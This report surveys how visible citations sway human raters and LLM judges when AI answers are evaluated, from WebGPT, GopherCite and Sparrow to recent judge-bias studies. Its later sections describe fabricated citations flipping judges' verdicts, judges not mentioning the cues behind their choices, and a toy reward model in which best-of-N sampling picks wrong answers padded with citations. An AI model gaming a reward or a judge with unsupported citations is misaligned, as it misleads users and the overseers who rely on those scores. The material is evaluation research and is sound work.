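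It also takes longer to establish that a page doesn't support a claim than to confirm that it does. A rater who finds the supporting sentence can stop reading, but one who doesn't has to read the whole page. Kim and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. Adding links to bare answers increased the time people spent on them by about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, where the sources were likely to conflict with the answer. A rater who gives up halfway down the page will probably give the answer the benefit of the doubt.

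## How did early systems show sources to raters, and what did that do to their win rates?

Visible sources probably did little to inflate the win rates of WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021), GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) and Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022), three early systems that cited sources. All three showed raters the passage behind an answer, which made checking much easier than if raters had to open a link. In most of the published comparisons, either both answers had sources or neither did. The exceptions include Sparrow's main comparison and many of the labels used to train Sparrow, where raters chose between answers with evidence and answers without.

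As technology these systems are long out of date, but their developers described the rating screens and instructions in unusual detail.

### What WebGPT's raters did

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, copy useful extracts and write an answer with numbered citations to them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its extracts and the titles and web domains of the pages they came from. The full procedure had six steps:

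1. Read the question, the first answer and its references.
2. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
3. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
6. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

Raters didn't have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it. For the final choice, Nakano and colleagues gave raters a rough order of priorities that put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

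Each comparison took about ten minutes, close to the eight minutes that Liu and colleagues' timings imply for checking two cited answers. Raters were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. But for most of the project, they had to complete the steps before the final choice in only 10% of comparisons. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so a few people's attitudes to citations could have strongly influenced the reward model.

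Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on raters' final choices, treating "much better" the same as "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons.

WebGPT's reward model received the extracts along with the question and the answer, so, unlike a model given only the answer and its citation numbers, it could in principle learn whether an extract supported a claim. The strongest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one.

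### WebGPT's two win rates

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures count a tie as half a win.

The demonstrators were contractors who had answered the questions using the same browser and collected extracts in the same way. Both answers therefore had references, so having them gave neither side an advantage. The number of citations could still have mattered, because WebGPT, unlike the demonstrators, used a reward model to choose answers that would suit the raters.

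Raters preferred the best of 64 answers, as picked by the reward model, to a single answer in 68% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the single-answer version would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the best-of-64 version. If raters liked heavy citing, the reward model could have learned to pick answers with more citations than the demonstrators used, which would explain some of the rise.

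Nakano and colleagues don't report how many citations each side had, but they print one pair of answers in full, about why some words count as bad. WebGPT cited one web page three times, while the demonstrator made four citations to two pages. WebGPT's reference list was longer, though, with five extracts from three pages, most of which the answer never cited. One pair is weak evidence about the rest, but the released comparisons include human answers, so anyone could count the citations.

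For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers, as Miroyan and colleagues later did with inline citations on Text Arena. Nakano's team gave two reasons. Reddit answers usually have no citations, so citations in WebGPT's answers would have shown raters which answer was which. The team also worried that its detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users care about, so it hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. It asked them to compare accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

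So visible citations on WebGPT's side did not contribute to its 69% win rate. The trust experiments suggested that showing citations for only one of two equally good answers might raise that answer's win rate from 50% to between 52% and 61%. If so, leaving WebGPT's citations in would have raised its win rate from 69% to between 71% and 78%.

A small imbalance remained because some Reddit answers contained links. Raters were told not to click them, and Nakano and colleagues suspected that this counted against those answers. If raters instead liked seeing links, the links would have helped the Reddit answers and made WebGPT's win rate slightly too low.

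Removing the citations also deprived raters of their easiest way to check claims. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, partly for that reason and partly because WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit's.

The WebGPT paper warned that citations made the model's answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much. It also warned that its labeling procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters can check a claim against the quoted extract, but they don't see the rest of the page or other pages that contradict the claim.

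### One answer, one passage

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, went further in making evidence easy to check. GopherCite supported each answer with a single passage, copied word for word from a page returned by Google. The rating screen showed the answer in a blue box and the page title and passage in a grey one. Raters saw no web address and were told to use only what was on the screen. Menick and colleagues objected to showing only a link because it leaves the checking to the user.

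Raters first judged whether each answer was "plausible" (a reasonable reply to the question) and "supported" (the passage was enough to convince them the whole answer was true). If only one answer passed both tests, they had to prefer it. Otherwise they could consider things like helpfulness, brevity and fluent English. They also had to explain each choice in at least seven words.

The instructions told raters that an "untrustworthy" model had written the answers and that an answer might be a deliberate lie. Menick and colleagues also tested people before letting them label training data. They kept only those who agreed with the researchers' own judgments at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 out of 100 passed.

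GopherCite's reward model was trained on 33,242 comparisons, using the same evidence the raters had, the passage without the rest of the page. It was trained to predict which answer raters preferred and whether each answer was plausible and supported, with equal weight on each task. Menick and colleagues created 5,817 of the comparisons artificially from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Some of these paired an answer that had a genuine supporting quote with the same answer and a quote made of random sentences, and labelled the genuine one as the winner. These pairs directly trained the reward model to penalize irrelevant evidence, which ordinary preference labels don't do.

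### Did raters notice a bad passage?

Menick and colleagues showed raters the correct answers to 115 factual questions, pairing each answer with different passages from Wikipedia. Raters had to say whether each passage supported the answer.

| Passage shown with the correct answer | Judged plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by human annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
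| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

A random sentence from the right article is much like an irrelevant citation. Raters almost never judged that such a sentence supported the answer, and Menick and colleagues attribute the exceptions to very short articles. Search Arena's voters tended to favour answers with more irrelevant citations, but they saw links instead of passages and were not asked whether the sources supported the answer.

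Menick and colleagues also had raters choose between two versions of the same correct answer, one with the annotators' passage and one with the closest-matching sentence. The version with the sentence won 34.5% of the time, with a 90% interval of about 27% to 42%. Because the answers were identical, this result directly measures a citation effect, with the weaker evidence lowering the win rate to about 16 percentage points below 50%.

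The raters' instructions could account for nearly all of that. Suppose raters always preferred an answer that passed both tests over one that didn't, and otherwise split evenly. The version with the sentence would then win

50% − (83.5% − 51.3%) / 2 = 33.9%

of the time, almost exactly what happened. The same calculation predicts that GopherCite, whose answers passed both tests 80.0% of the time, would win 48% of comparisons with the annotators' answers and passages. It won 49.5%. The rule does worse for an older question-answering system, predicting 37% when the real figure was 28%. On short factual questions, then, GopherCite's win rate seems to have been largely a measure of plausibility and support, as its designers intended.

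The raters were carefully selected and followed an explicit rule, so other raters might be less strict. The experiment also never compared an irrelevant passage with no passage, a comparison that would show whether raters reward useless evidence.

### GopherCite against Reddit

For longer explanations, Menick and colleagues used a different screen to compare GopherCite with top-voted ELI5 answers. They kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, so that both sides would have sources, and left out answers that relied on other ELI5 posts. They put the citations in a standard format and merged GopherCite's answer and passage into one block of text, often ending with the web address. Their results cover 121 questions.

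Raters were told that every answer would cite sources. They were not to visit the pages, but could judge each page's likely reliability by its address or title. They no longer had to say whether the evidence supported the answer, and one criterion was that "convincing answers are better". This setup is much closer to an ordinary comparison screen, where a rater can give credit for a respectable-looking source without knowing what it contains.

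GopherCite won 42.9% of the time against the Reddit answers, with a 90% interval of about 36% to 50%. In a separate test on the same questions, raters had found 66.9% of the answers from a similar version of GopherCite both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues don't report how often the linked pages supported the Reddit answers, so we can't tell from this result which answers had better evidence.

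The two sides also presented sources differently. GopherCite always quoted a passage, while the Reddit answers had whatever links their writers had included. If visible quotations attract votes, this should have helped GopherCite, but it still lost. Raters' comments suggest they often chose based on structure. GopherCite's answers were also shorter on average, even though the team had filtered the Reddit answers by length.

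The gap between 69% and 42.9% doesn't show that WebGPT was much better than GopherCite. Menick and colleagues warn that their figures aren't comparable with WebGPT's, because the questions, raters and instructions all differed. GopherCite was also compared with stronger answers, because the Reddit answers were chosen for having links, and people who cite sources tend to write better answers. The presence of citations can't explain much of the gap, because in both comparisons the two sides were about equally likely to include them.

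### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues stress that a supported answer can be untrue. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who compared the same answers with a list of trusted ones, judged only 22.2% truthful and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true. The requirement to quote makes such mistakes more likely, because it's hard to find a page to quote that says Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

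Even if a comparison screen made raters perfect judges of support, they would therefore still reward some false answers. The instructions partly addressed this problem, since raters were supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they already knew it was false. But they weren't supposed to look anything up.

### Sparrow: choosing between cited and uncited answers

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow, a chatbot that could reply directly or search Google first. If it searched, raters saw a passage of up to about 500 characters beside the reply. Raters had to choose between replies with and without evidence so that Sparrow could learn when evidence was worth showing.

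In the most common type of training comparison, raters chose the best of four replies, two with evidence and two without. Before seeing the replies, they said whether the chatbot should search the internet. They then judged whether each reply was plausible, whether the replies with evidence were supported, and whether the replies without evidence *could* be supported by facts from the internet. That last question probably reduced the advantage of visible sources a little, because it led raters to consider that a reply without evidence might be just as well founded.

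Glaese and colleagues trained their reward model for replies with evidence on about 73,000 comparisons, including 23,412 from GopherCite. In about 60% of these comparisons, replies could come with or without evidence, so a preference for visible sources could directly affect the labels. As with GopherCite, they also trained the reward model to predict whether raters found a reply plausible and supported, which gave it some training signal about the quality of the evidence.

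The raters don't seem to have rewarded evidence indiscriminately. Glaese and colleagues report that the reward model gave lower scores to replies with unnecessary or weak evidence. Sparrow also agreed with raters about whether a turn needed evidence around 90% of the time, but that test included 100 conversational questions, where it's easy to tell that no source is needed. In 7% of cases, Sparrow gave no evidence when raters had said it was needed. Raters changed their minds in about half of those cases after reading the reply.

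Glaese and colleagues worried that raters in a two-way comparison would "default to preferring the option with or without evidence" instead of reading carefully. So in their main evaluation, they compared each version of Sparrow, which could choose whether to search, with two baselines at once, one that always searched and one that never did.

This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose all three replies are equally good and visible evidence multiplies a reply's odds of winning by 1.5, which is the same as winning 60% of the time against an equal reply without evidence. If Sparrow shows evidence, its share of the votes is

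1.5 / (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 37.5%

instead of 33.3%. Against only the baseline that never searched, its win rate would have risen from 50% to 60%. The third reply cuts the bias from ten percentage points to about four, because Sparrow has to share the benefit with another reply that has evidence.

After talking to Sparrow, raters called it trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the baseline that never searched. But Sparrow had also gone through more training and answered correctly more often, so the evidence display may have had little to do with the difference.

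In a separate comparison, raters chose between Sparrow and GopherCite answers using GopherCite's interface and ELI5 questions. Sparrow always searched in this test, so both answers had evidence. Sparrow won 63% of the time (90% interval, 56% to 70%), although raters judged its answers plausible and supported slightly less often than GopherCite's (54% against 59%). The rule that worked well for short factual answers would have predicted a win rate of about 47%. For these longer explanations, raters must have given considerable weight to something other than support, even with the passages on screen.

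### Which way would each design push a win rate?

The table assumes that raters reward visible sources and shows how this would change the win rate of the system under test.

| Comparison | Sources on screen | Pages or links | Win rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT and demonstrators | both sides, with extracts | no outside research required | 56% | small, upwards if WebGPT cited more |
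| WebGPT and Reddit | removed from WebGPT, some links left on Reddit | told not to click | 69% | none, or slightly downwards |
| GopherCite and annotators' answers | both sides, one passage each | told to use only the screen | 49.5% | little or none |
| GopherCite and Reddit | both sides, with a quotation only guaranteed for GopherCite | told not to visit | 42.9% | slightly upwards |
| Sparrow and two baselines | one baseline always, one never, Sparrow when it searched | passage shown | three-way | upwards, but less than in a two-way test |
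| Sparrow and GopherCite | both sides | passage shown | 63% | little or none |

The largest distortion comes from showing sources on only one side, which none of the two-way comparisons did. Suppose, for example, that Menick and colleagues had removed the links from the Reddit answers but kept GopherCite's sources. If a visible source multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5, GopherCite's win rate against Reddit would have risen from 42.9% to about 53%, and people would have appeared to prefer GopherCite even though the answers were the same.

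The result would reverse if raters preferred a cited answer to an equally good uncited one about 57% of the time, which is within the range the trust experiments suggest. This calculation assumes that raters value a Reddit link as much as GopherCite's quotation and link.

Showing sources on both sides cancels most of this bias. But if raters see only links and don't open them, the better-supported answer gets no credit for its evidence, and its win rate will be lower than if they had checked. Showing passages largely solves that problem for short factual claims, as the random sentences showed, but takes raters longer to read.

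Removing citations from both answers keeps raters from rewarding how citations look, but it also keeps them from using the sources to catch mistakes. This helps a system whose errors are easy to catch from its own sources. WebGPT's raters could use a search engine instead, but Nakano and colleagues note that even then, judging accuracy without references often takes expertise.

### What a later comparison discloses

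Raters also compared human writers with OpenScholar, a more recent system that answers questions about scientific literature and cites its sources. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes an evaluation based on 108 questions that experts had already answered. For each comparison, an expert saw the question, a human-written answer and an answer from one of three systems: OpenScholar with GPT-4o, OpenScholar with a much smaller model, or GPT-4o without search. The experts scored both answers with the same rubrics, including coverage, organisation and relevance, and never judged answers to their own questions.

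All three systems produced citations, but OpenScholar could cite papers it had retrieved, while GPT-4o had to supply references from memory, which makes fabrication much more likely. Experts could penalise invented references if they recognised or looked up the citations, but would give GPT-4o the same credit as OpenScholar if they only noticed that references were present.

These details show that nobody graded answers to their own question and that the same criteria applied to both sides. Estimating how much visible sources contributed to a win rate also requires knowing how many references each side had, whether the references had the same format, and whether the experts opened them. WebGPT's and GopherCite's developers answered some of these questions by describing the screens raters saw and publishing the instructions, but neither reported citation counts for the two sides.

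With expert raters, heavier citing could even lower a system's win rate, given the preference for fewer citations that Hou and colleagues found.

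## Are automated judges swayed by references too?

References do sway automated judges, but not always towards the answer that has them. In tests since 2024, fake citations have changed some judges' verdicts, while real references have lowered another judge's scores. In the clearest recent result, Hou and colleagues damaged an answer's reference list but left its text alone. All four judges they tested then chose that answer less often, although none could open a source.

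This matters for human labels because automated judges now do much of the evaluation that people used to do. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on training methods from 2022 to 2024, eight of which relied only on automated judges for their main results. A judge usually receives the question and the two answers as plain text, so it gets "[3]" or "(Li et al. 2025a)" but not the cited source, much like a human rater who never opens the links.

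### Two early tests that seem to disagree

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built on the fake-reference experiment by Chen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers, had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, web address or quotation from a famous person as a citation to fit one answer, and checked whether each judge's verdict changed. Because the judges' output was partly random, they also asked each judge the same question twice.

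| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With only 150 pairs, the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could easily be due to chance. Web addresses, the format closest to the links in most AI answers, changed the fewest verdicts. Averaged over the six judges, 82% of verdicts stayed the same after a fake web address, compared with 78% after a book and 77% after a quotation.

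These rates count changes in either direction, so a judge that disliked citations would look just as unstable as one that liked them. In the paper's example, the fake citation is added to the worse answer. If the paper did this throughout, most of the extra changes favoured the answer with the citation. The judges' written explanations also suggest that they favoured citations, since some praised answers for citing sources that didn't exist.

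Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit this weakness and failed. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and altered answers from a small model based on Llama 3. In one version, they added a list of real references on the general subject to the end of each answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to match GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text. The scores fell by 49% and 48%, and the judge often called the citations "unnecessary".

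In a separate test on another model's answers, adding a serious factual error to each answer lowered the score by only 13%. This loss and the loss from references are both relative to the starting score, so comparing them may overstate the harm references do. A similar model scored just 4.3 out of 100 with a different judge. If the starting score was that low here, halving it would mean losing about two points.

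The two results are compatible. Ye and colleagues added one invented citation to answers from general preference datasets, while Feuer and colleagues added several real ones to answers on a benchmark with many technical questions, where few people would expect a bibliography. The benchmark's judge was also instructed to value concise answers. Both experiments made the answers longer, so neither fully isolates the effect of the citations. Both also used models that are now at least two years old. The results are mainly useful as a warning that a reference can help or hurt depending on where it appears.

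### Do newer models fall for citations?

Newer judges seem to respond little to a citation that looks good but strongly to one that looks bad. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored single answers from 1 to 10. A language model had added a plausible academic citation to some answers and a citation meant to count against the answer to others.

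The published breakdown for citations covers only Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker judges. Plausible citations raised its scores by 0.02 points on average, while unfavourable ones lowered them by 0.79. On medical research questions, the effects were +0.21 and −1.25. GPT-4.1's average was +0.02, but that figure combines citations with four other favourable cues, such as a claim that an expert had polished the answer. So there is little sign that a respectable reference raises a stronger judge's scores, at least when the judge scores one answer at a time.

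Models that reason step by step may still defer to authority on questions of fact. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests in which researchers added authoritative statements supporting wrong answers. The models' accuracy held up fairly well on human-preference data but suffered more on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a correct initial verdict because of cited misinformation.

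*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests the most recent models. Each model responded to a single claim, true or false, that came with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Another model then labelled each response as accurate or not. Fabricated citations raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on true claims from 32% to 47%, and GPT 5.4 mini's from 18% to 37%. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered both models' error rates. Both models were therefore more likely to reject a claim when it came with a fabricated citation, whether or not the claim was true.

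Gemma 4 31B made more errors on both kinds of claim, and DeepSeek V3.2 changed little. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models weren't just detecting fake citations. The labelling model had to give each response a single label, so some of the "errors" may be responses that accepted the claim but disputed its source. Khurana and colleagues didn't ask any model to choose between two answers. If the pattern carries over to such choices, two companies using different judges could get opposite citation biases.

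### What four judges favour in a cited answer

Hou and colleagues made the most direct comparison between automated judges and people. They gave the answer pairs from SciArena and ResearchQA to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B. All four are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and only Skywork was trained specifically as a judge. The human raters could look up the sources, but the judges had only the text. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and analyzed its choices in much the same way as the human votes.

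The table shows how many percentage points a typical lead in each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning. Brackets mark effects that aren't statistically significant.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SciArena** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
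| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| **ResearchQA** | | | | | |
| Citation diversity | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
| Number of citations | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
| Mismatched citations | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured varied sources about three to four times as strongly as people did. But that doesn't necessarily mean they give citations more weight. Votes from 102 researchers with different tastes are noisier than verdicts from one model with its randomness turned off, and noise shrinks every effect. The judges also responded more strongly than people to unique content. The diversity effect is about 0.4 times the size of the unique-content effect in the human votes and 0.3 to 0.8 times in the judges' verdicts,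 a much smaller difference. The judges' prompt also included an instruction to consider "appropriate use of citations". On ResearchQA, the diversity effect was larger in people's votes than in any judge's verdicts.

The judges differ more from each other than from people in how they respond to the number of citations. Skywork's 12.8-point penalty for more citations on SciArena is over three times the human penalty, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. Like the human penalty, Skywork's is mostly for citing the same sources repeatedly. Skywork showed no clear penalty on ResearchQA, so the penalty doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the model.

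People and the automated judges differ most clearly over mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. People penalised these by about ten points, and none of the four judges clearly did. The judges' margins of error are probably too narrow, and could be so by a factor of up to 1.4, because Hou and colleagues treated the two orders of a pair as separate observations. Even the wider margins rule out a ten-point penalty for all four judges, but most of them could still have a penalty of three or four points.

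### Changing only the reference list

Those results are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took ResearchQA's 169 pairs, picked one answer in each at random, and altered its reference list in one of four ways:

1. They changed every publication year to a future year.
2. They changed every year to a wrong past year, chosen at random.
3. They scrambled the words within each title.
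4. They swapped the links around, so that titles no longer matched their web addresses.

The answer's text and its citation numbers stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts is a citation effect in the strict sense. The first three alterations each made all four judges choose the altered answer less often, by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links lowered its chances by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork. (This last test used the 126 pairs where the chosen answer had at least two references.)

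Many individual verdicts changed too. When a judge had originally preferred an answer in both orders, scrambled titles made the judge switch in at least one order in 36% to 46% of cases, depending on the judge. Wrong past years did so in 37% to 67% of cases.

The judges marked down bad references, but apparently not by checking whether they were plausible. With every judge, wrong past years did more harm than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A plausibility check should have produced the opposite result, because a paper can't have come out in a year that hasn't happened yet, whereas a wrong past year often looks fine unless you know the paper.

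One possible reason is that the judges prefer recent dates. A random past year can make a 2023 paper look decades old, while a future year makes it look new. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found this preference when they attached false dates to 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Hou and colleagues found no significant preference for newer papers on SciArena, but most of the papers there were recent, so the differences in age may have been too small to matter.

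Date preference can't explain everything, since future years also hurt. A model also has no access to today's date unless it is given, so it may not treat a year just after its training data ends as impossible. Alternatively, a random past year may clash with the title, as 1978 would for a paper on chatbots. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Hou and colleagues leave open how far the judges were assessing validity at all.

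Of the four alterations, swapped links are the closest to irrelevant citations, because the list looks normal but the links lead to the wrong papers. The judges barely reacted to swapped links but reacted strongly to scrambled titles, which look broken on the screen. We would expect this from judges that can see the references but not the sources. However, the experiment never added irrelevant citations or removed all citations, so it doesn't show whether these judges reward citations just for being there. Nobody showed the altered lists to people either, and they might have missed the wrong years.

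A judge's explanations won't reliably reveal the problem. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, neither model mentioned the date labels, and both justified their choices with qualities such as clarity or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar results for six judges, four of which never acknowledged the dates on everyday questions. In 2024, by contrast, some judges openly praised fake citations, which made their bias easier to detect.

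### Why agreement with people can't clear a judge

Developers often validate an automated judge by checking how often it agrees with human votes. But if the judge and the voters shared a bias toward citations, that bias would raise their agreement, just as it would between the experts and users on Search Arena.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 300 of them, the answers are equally good but one has extra irrelevant citations, and raters choose that one 57% of the time (roughly what Search Arena's coefficient would imply if it were entirely causal). A judge that ignores the citations and picks at random agrees with 150 of these votes. A judge that always picks the answer with more citations agrees with 171. If both judges agree with people on 75% of the other 700 pairs, their overall agreement is 67.5% and 69.6%. The biased judge looks better, although it picks the answer with extra irrelevant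 citations every time and people do so only slightly more than half the time.

A judge can also agree with people on most answers but respond differently to citations. Only a minority of ResearchQA's answers had mismatched citations, so a judge could ignore mismatches and still agree with people nearly as often. Hou and colleagues chose Skywork because it ranked first on a benchmark for judging answers based on retrieved sources, yet on SciArena, citation count affected its judgments far more than any other judge's. They warn that a single accuracy or correlation figure can obscure such quirks.

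Rankings of whole systems have the same weakness. Feuer and colleagues compared how several benchmarks ranked eight leading models of 2024. Arena-Hard, which uses an automated judge, correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which are based on more conventional tests. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and people reasonably want more from an answer than correct facts. Still, an automated judge can agree closely with human votes and be a much weaker guide to whether the answers are right.

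## Does training on these labels teach models to cite without support?

Training on these labels could teach models to cite without support, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Researchers have traced how labels affect model behaviour for other surface features, such as a keyword, and a reward that counted citations would probably work the same way. The closest study found that released models fabricate citations far more often than the base models they came from, but most of that increase came before the training stage that uses preference labels.

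### From label to habit

If cited answers win more often, a reward model can learn to give higher scores to citations, even if raters were responding to something else, such as quality. Training then makes the chatbot produce more of whatever scores well. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this with the word "AI" in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a chatbot so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and didn't. GPT-4.1, in place of human raters, ranked four answers to each question, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the chosen answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

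When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned "AI" from 20% to 60%, and two standard training methods raised it to nearly 100%. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the word about equally good, the word did not become more common.

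The link they built between the word and quality was unusually strong, and surely stronger than the one between citations and quality. Still, the result means that a reward model trained on Search Arena's votes could learn to score citations highly even if the voters never noticed the citations.

If a model cites more after training, that doesn't prove the reward model favors citations. In the same experiment, independent reward models with no preference for "AI" also selected more answers containing the word, because those answers were better.

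### A toy reward

Suppose a reward model has learned this rule:

reward = a × correct + c × number of citations

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1.5 and c is 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a right answer then beats an equally cited wrong one 82% of the time, and an answer with one extra citation beats an otherwise equal one 60% of the time.

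A wrong answer with n citations outscores a right answer with none when c × n is greater than a. Here that means n greater than 3.75, so the wrong answer needs at least four citations (a score of 1.6 against 1.5).

A lead of 0.1 points corresponds to winning only 52% of the time. But if a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, as WebGPT's developers did with 64, even that small a lead decides the choice every time. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are right with no citations, 20% are wrong with no citations, and 10% are wrong with four citations. If the developer samples N answers, the one kept is a wrong answer with four citations whenever the sample contains one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^N.

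| Answers sampled | Average reward of the winner | Winner is right | Winner is wrong with four citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 77% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.53 | 65% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.58 | 19% | 81% |
| 64 | 1.60 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With two samples, accuracy improves because the reward model gives right answers higher scores. With more samples, accuracy collapses while the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only the reward would miss the drop.

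Reinforcement learning can do the same thing more gradually. It usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The share of wrong answers with four citations would rise from 10% to 28% with β at 0.1, and to 95% with β at 0.02.

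The collapse depends on some pessimistic assumptions. If the chatbot sometimes gave a right answer with four citations, that answer would get the highest score, 3.1. So the risk is greatest on questions where the chatbot's answers are rarely both right and well cited. The rule also adds the same bonus for every citation. Ding and colleagues found similar ratings for one and five citations, which might suggest that raters care only whether an answer has any sources. In that case, the bonus would stop at 0.4 and a wrong answer could never outscore a right one.

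Support is much easier to damage than accuracy. A right answer with one supporting citation scores 1.9, and the same answer with three irrelevant citations added scores 3.1. No threshold protects the better-sourced version, because the rule has no term for support. (Some newer systems add one, including *DR Tulu* (2025).)

### Surface features in real reward models

Citations aren't among the features that most studies of reward models test, but the results for other features make a citation weight plausible.

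Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined four reward models trained on the same preference data. That data favoured some surface features. When only one of two answers used a list, the one with the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They then used the double-rewriting method from *RATE* to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice, but at −0.12 with people's choices.

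So a reward model can favour a feature more than people do. The training data clearly affect this. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models with extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the feature, the average gap between how often models and people favoured it fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. GopherCite's developers had done something similar with random quotations. The imbalance in the data may not be the only cause, since a language model could pick up such preferences before it is trained on labels.

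A small preference can be enough to rank a false answer first. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give the example of a short, correct answer about why leaves change colour and a longer one that uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. That lead corresponds to a win rate of only 50.4%, but picking the highest score would select the false answer.

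*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from Arena in which style favored one answer and the human voter chose the other. Four models agreed with the voters in only 20% to 36% of pairs, and the fifth in 51%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The test deliberately uses the hardest cases, so these rates don't measure the models' general accuracy.

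Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained chatbots with one of the reward models, first in its original form and then after reducing its sensitivity to surface features. Chatbots trained with the edited reward model produced less padding and flattery, at similar quality. This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for surface features affects the chatbot trained with it, though again the evidence does not cover citations.

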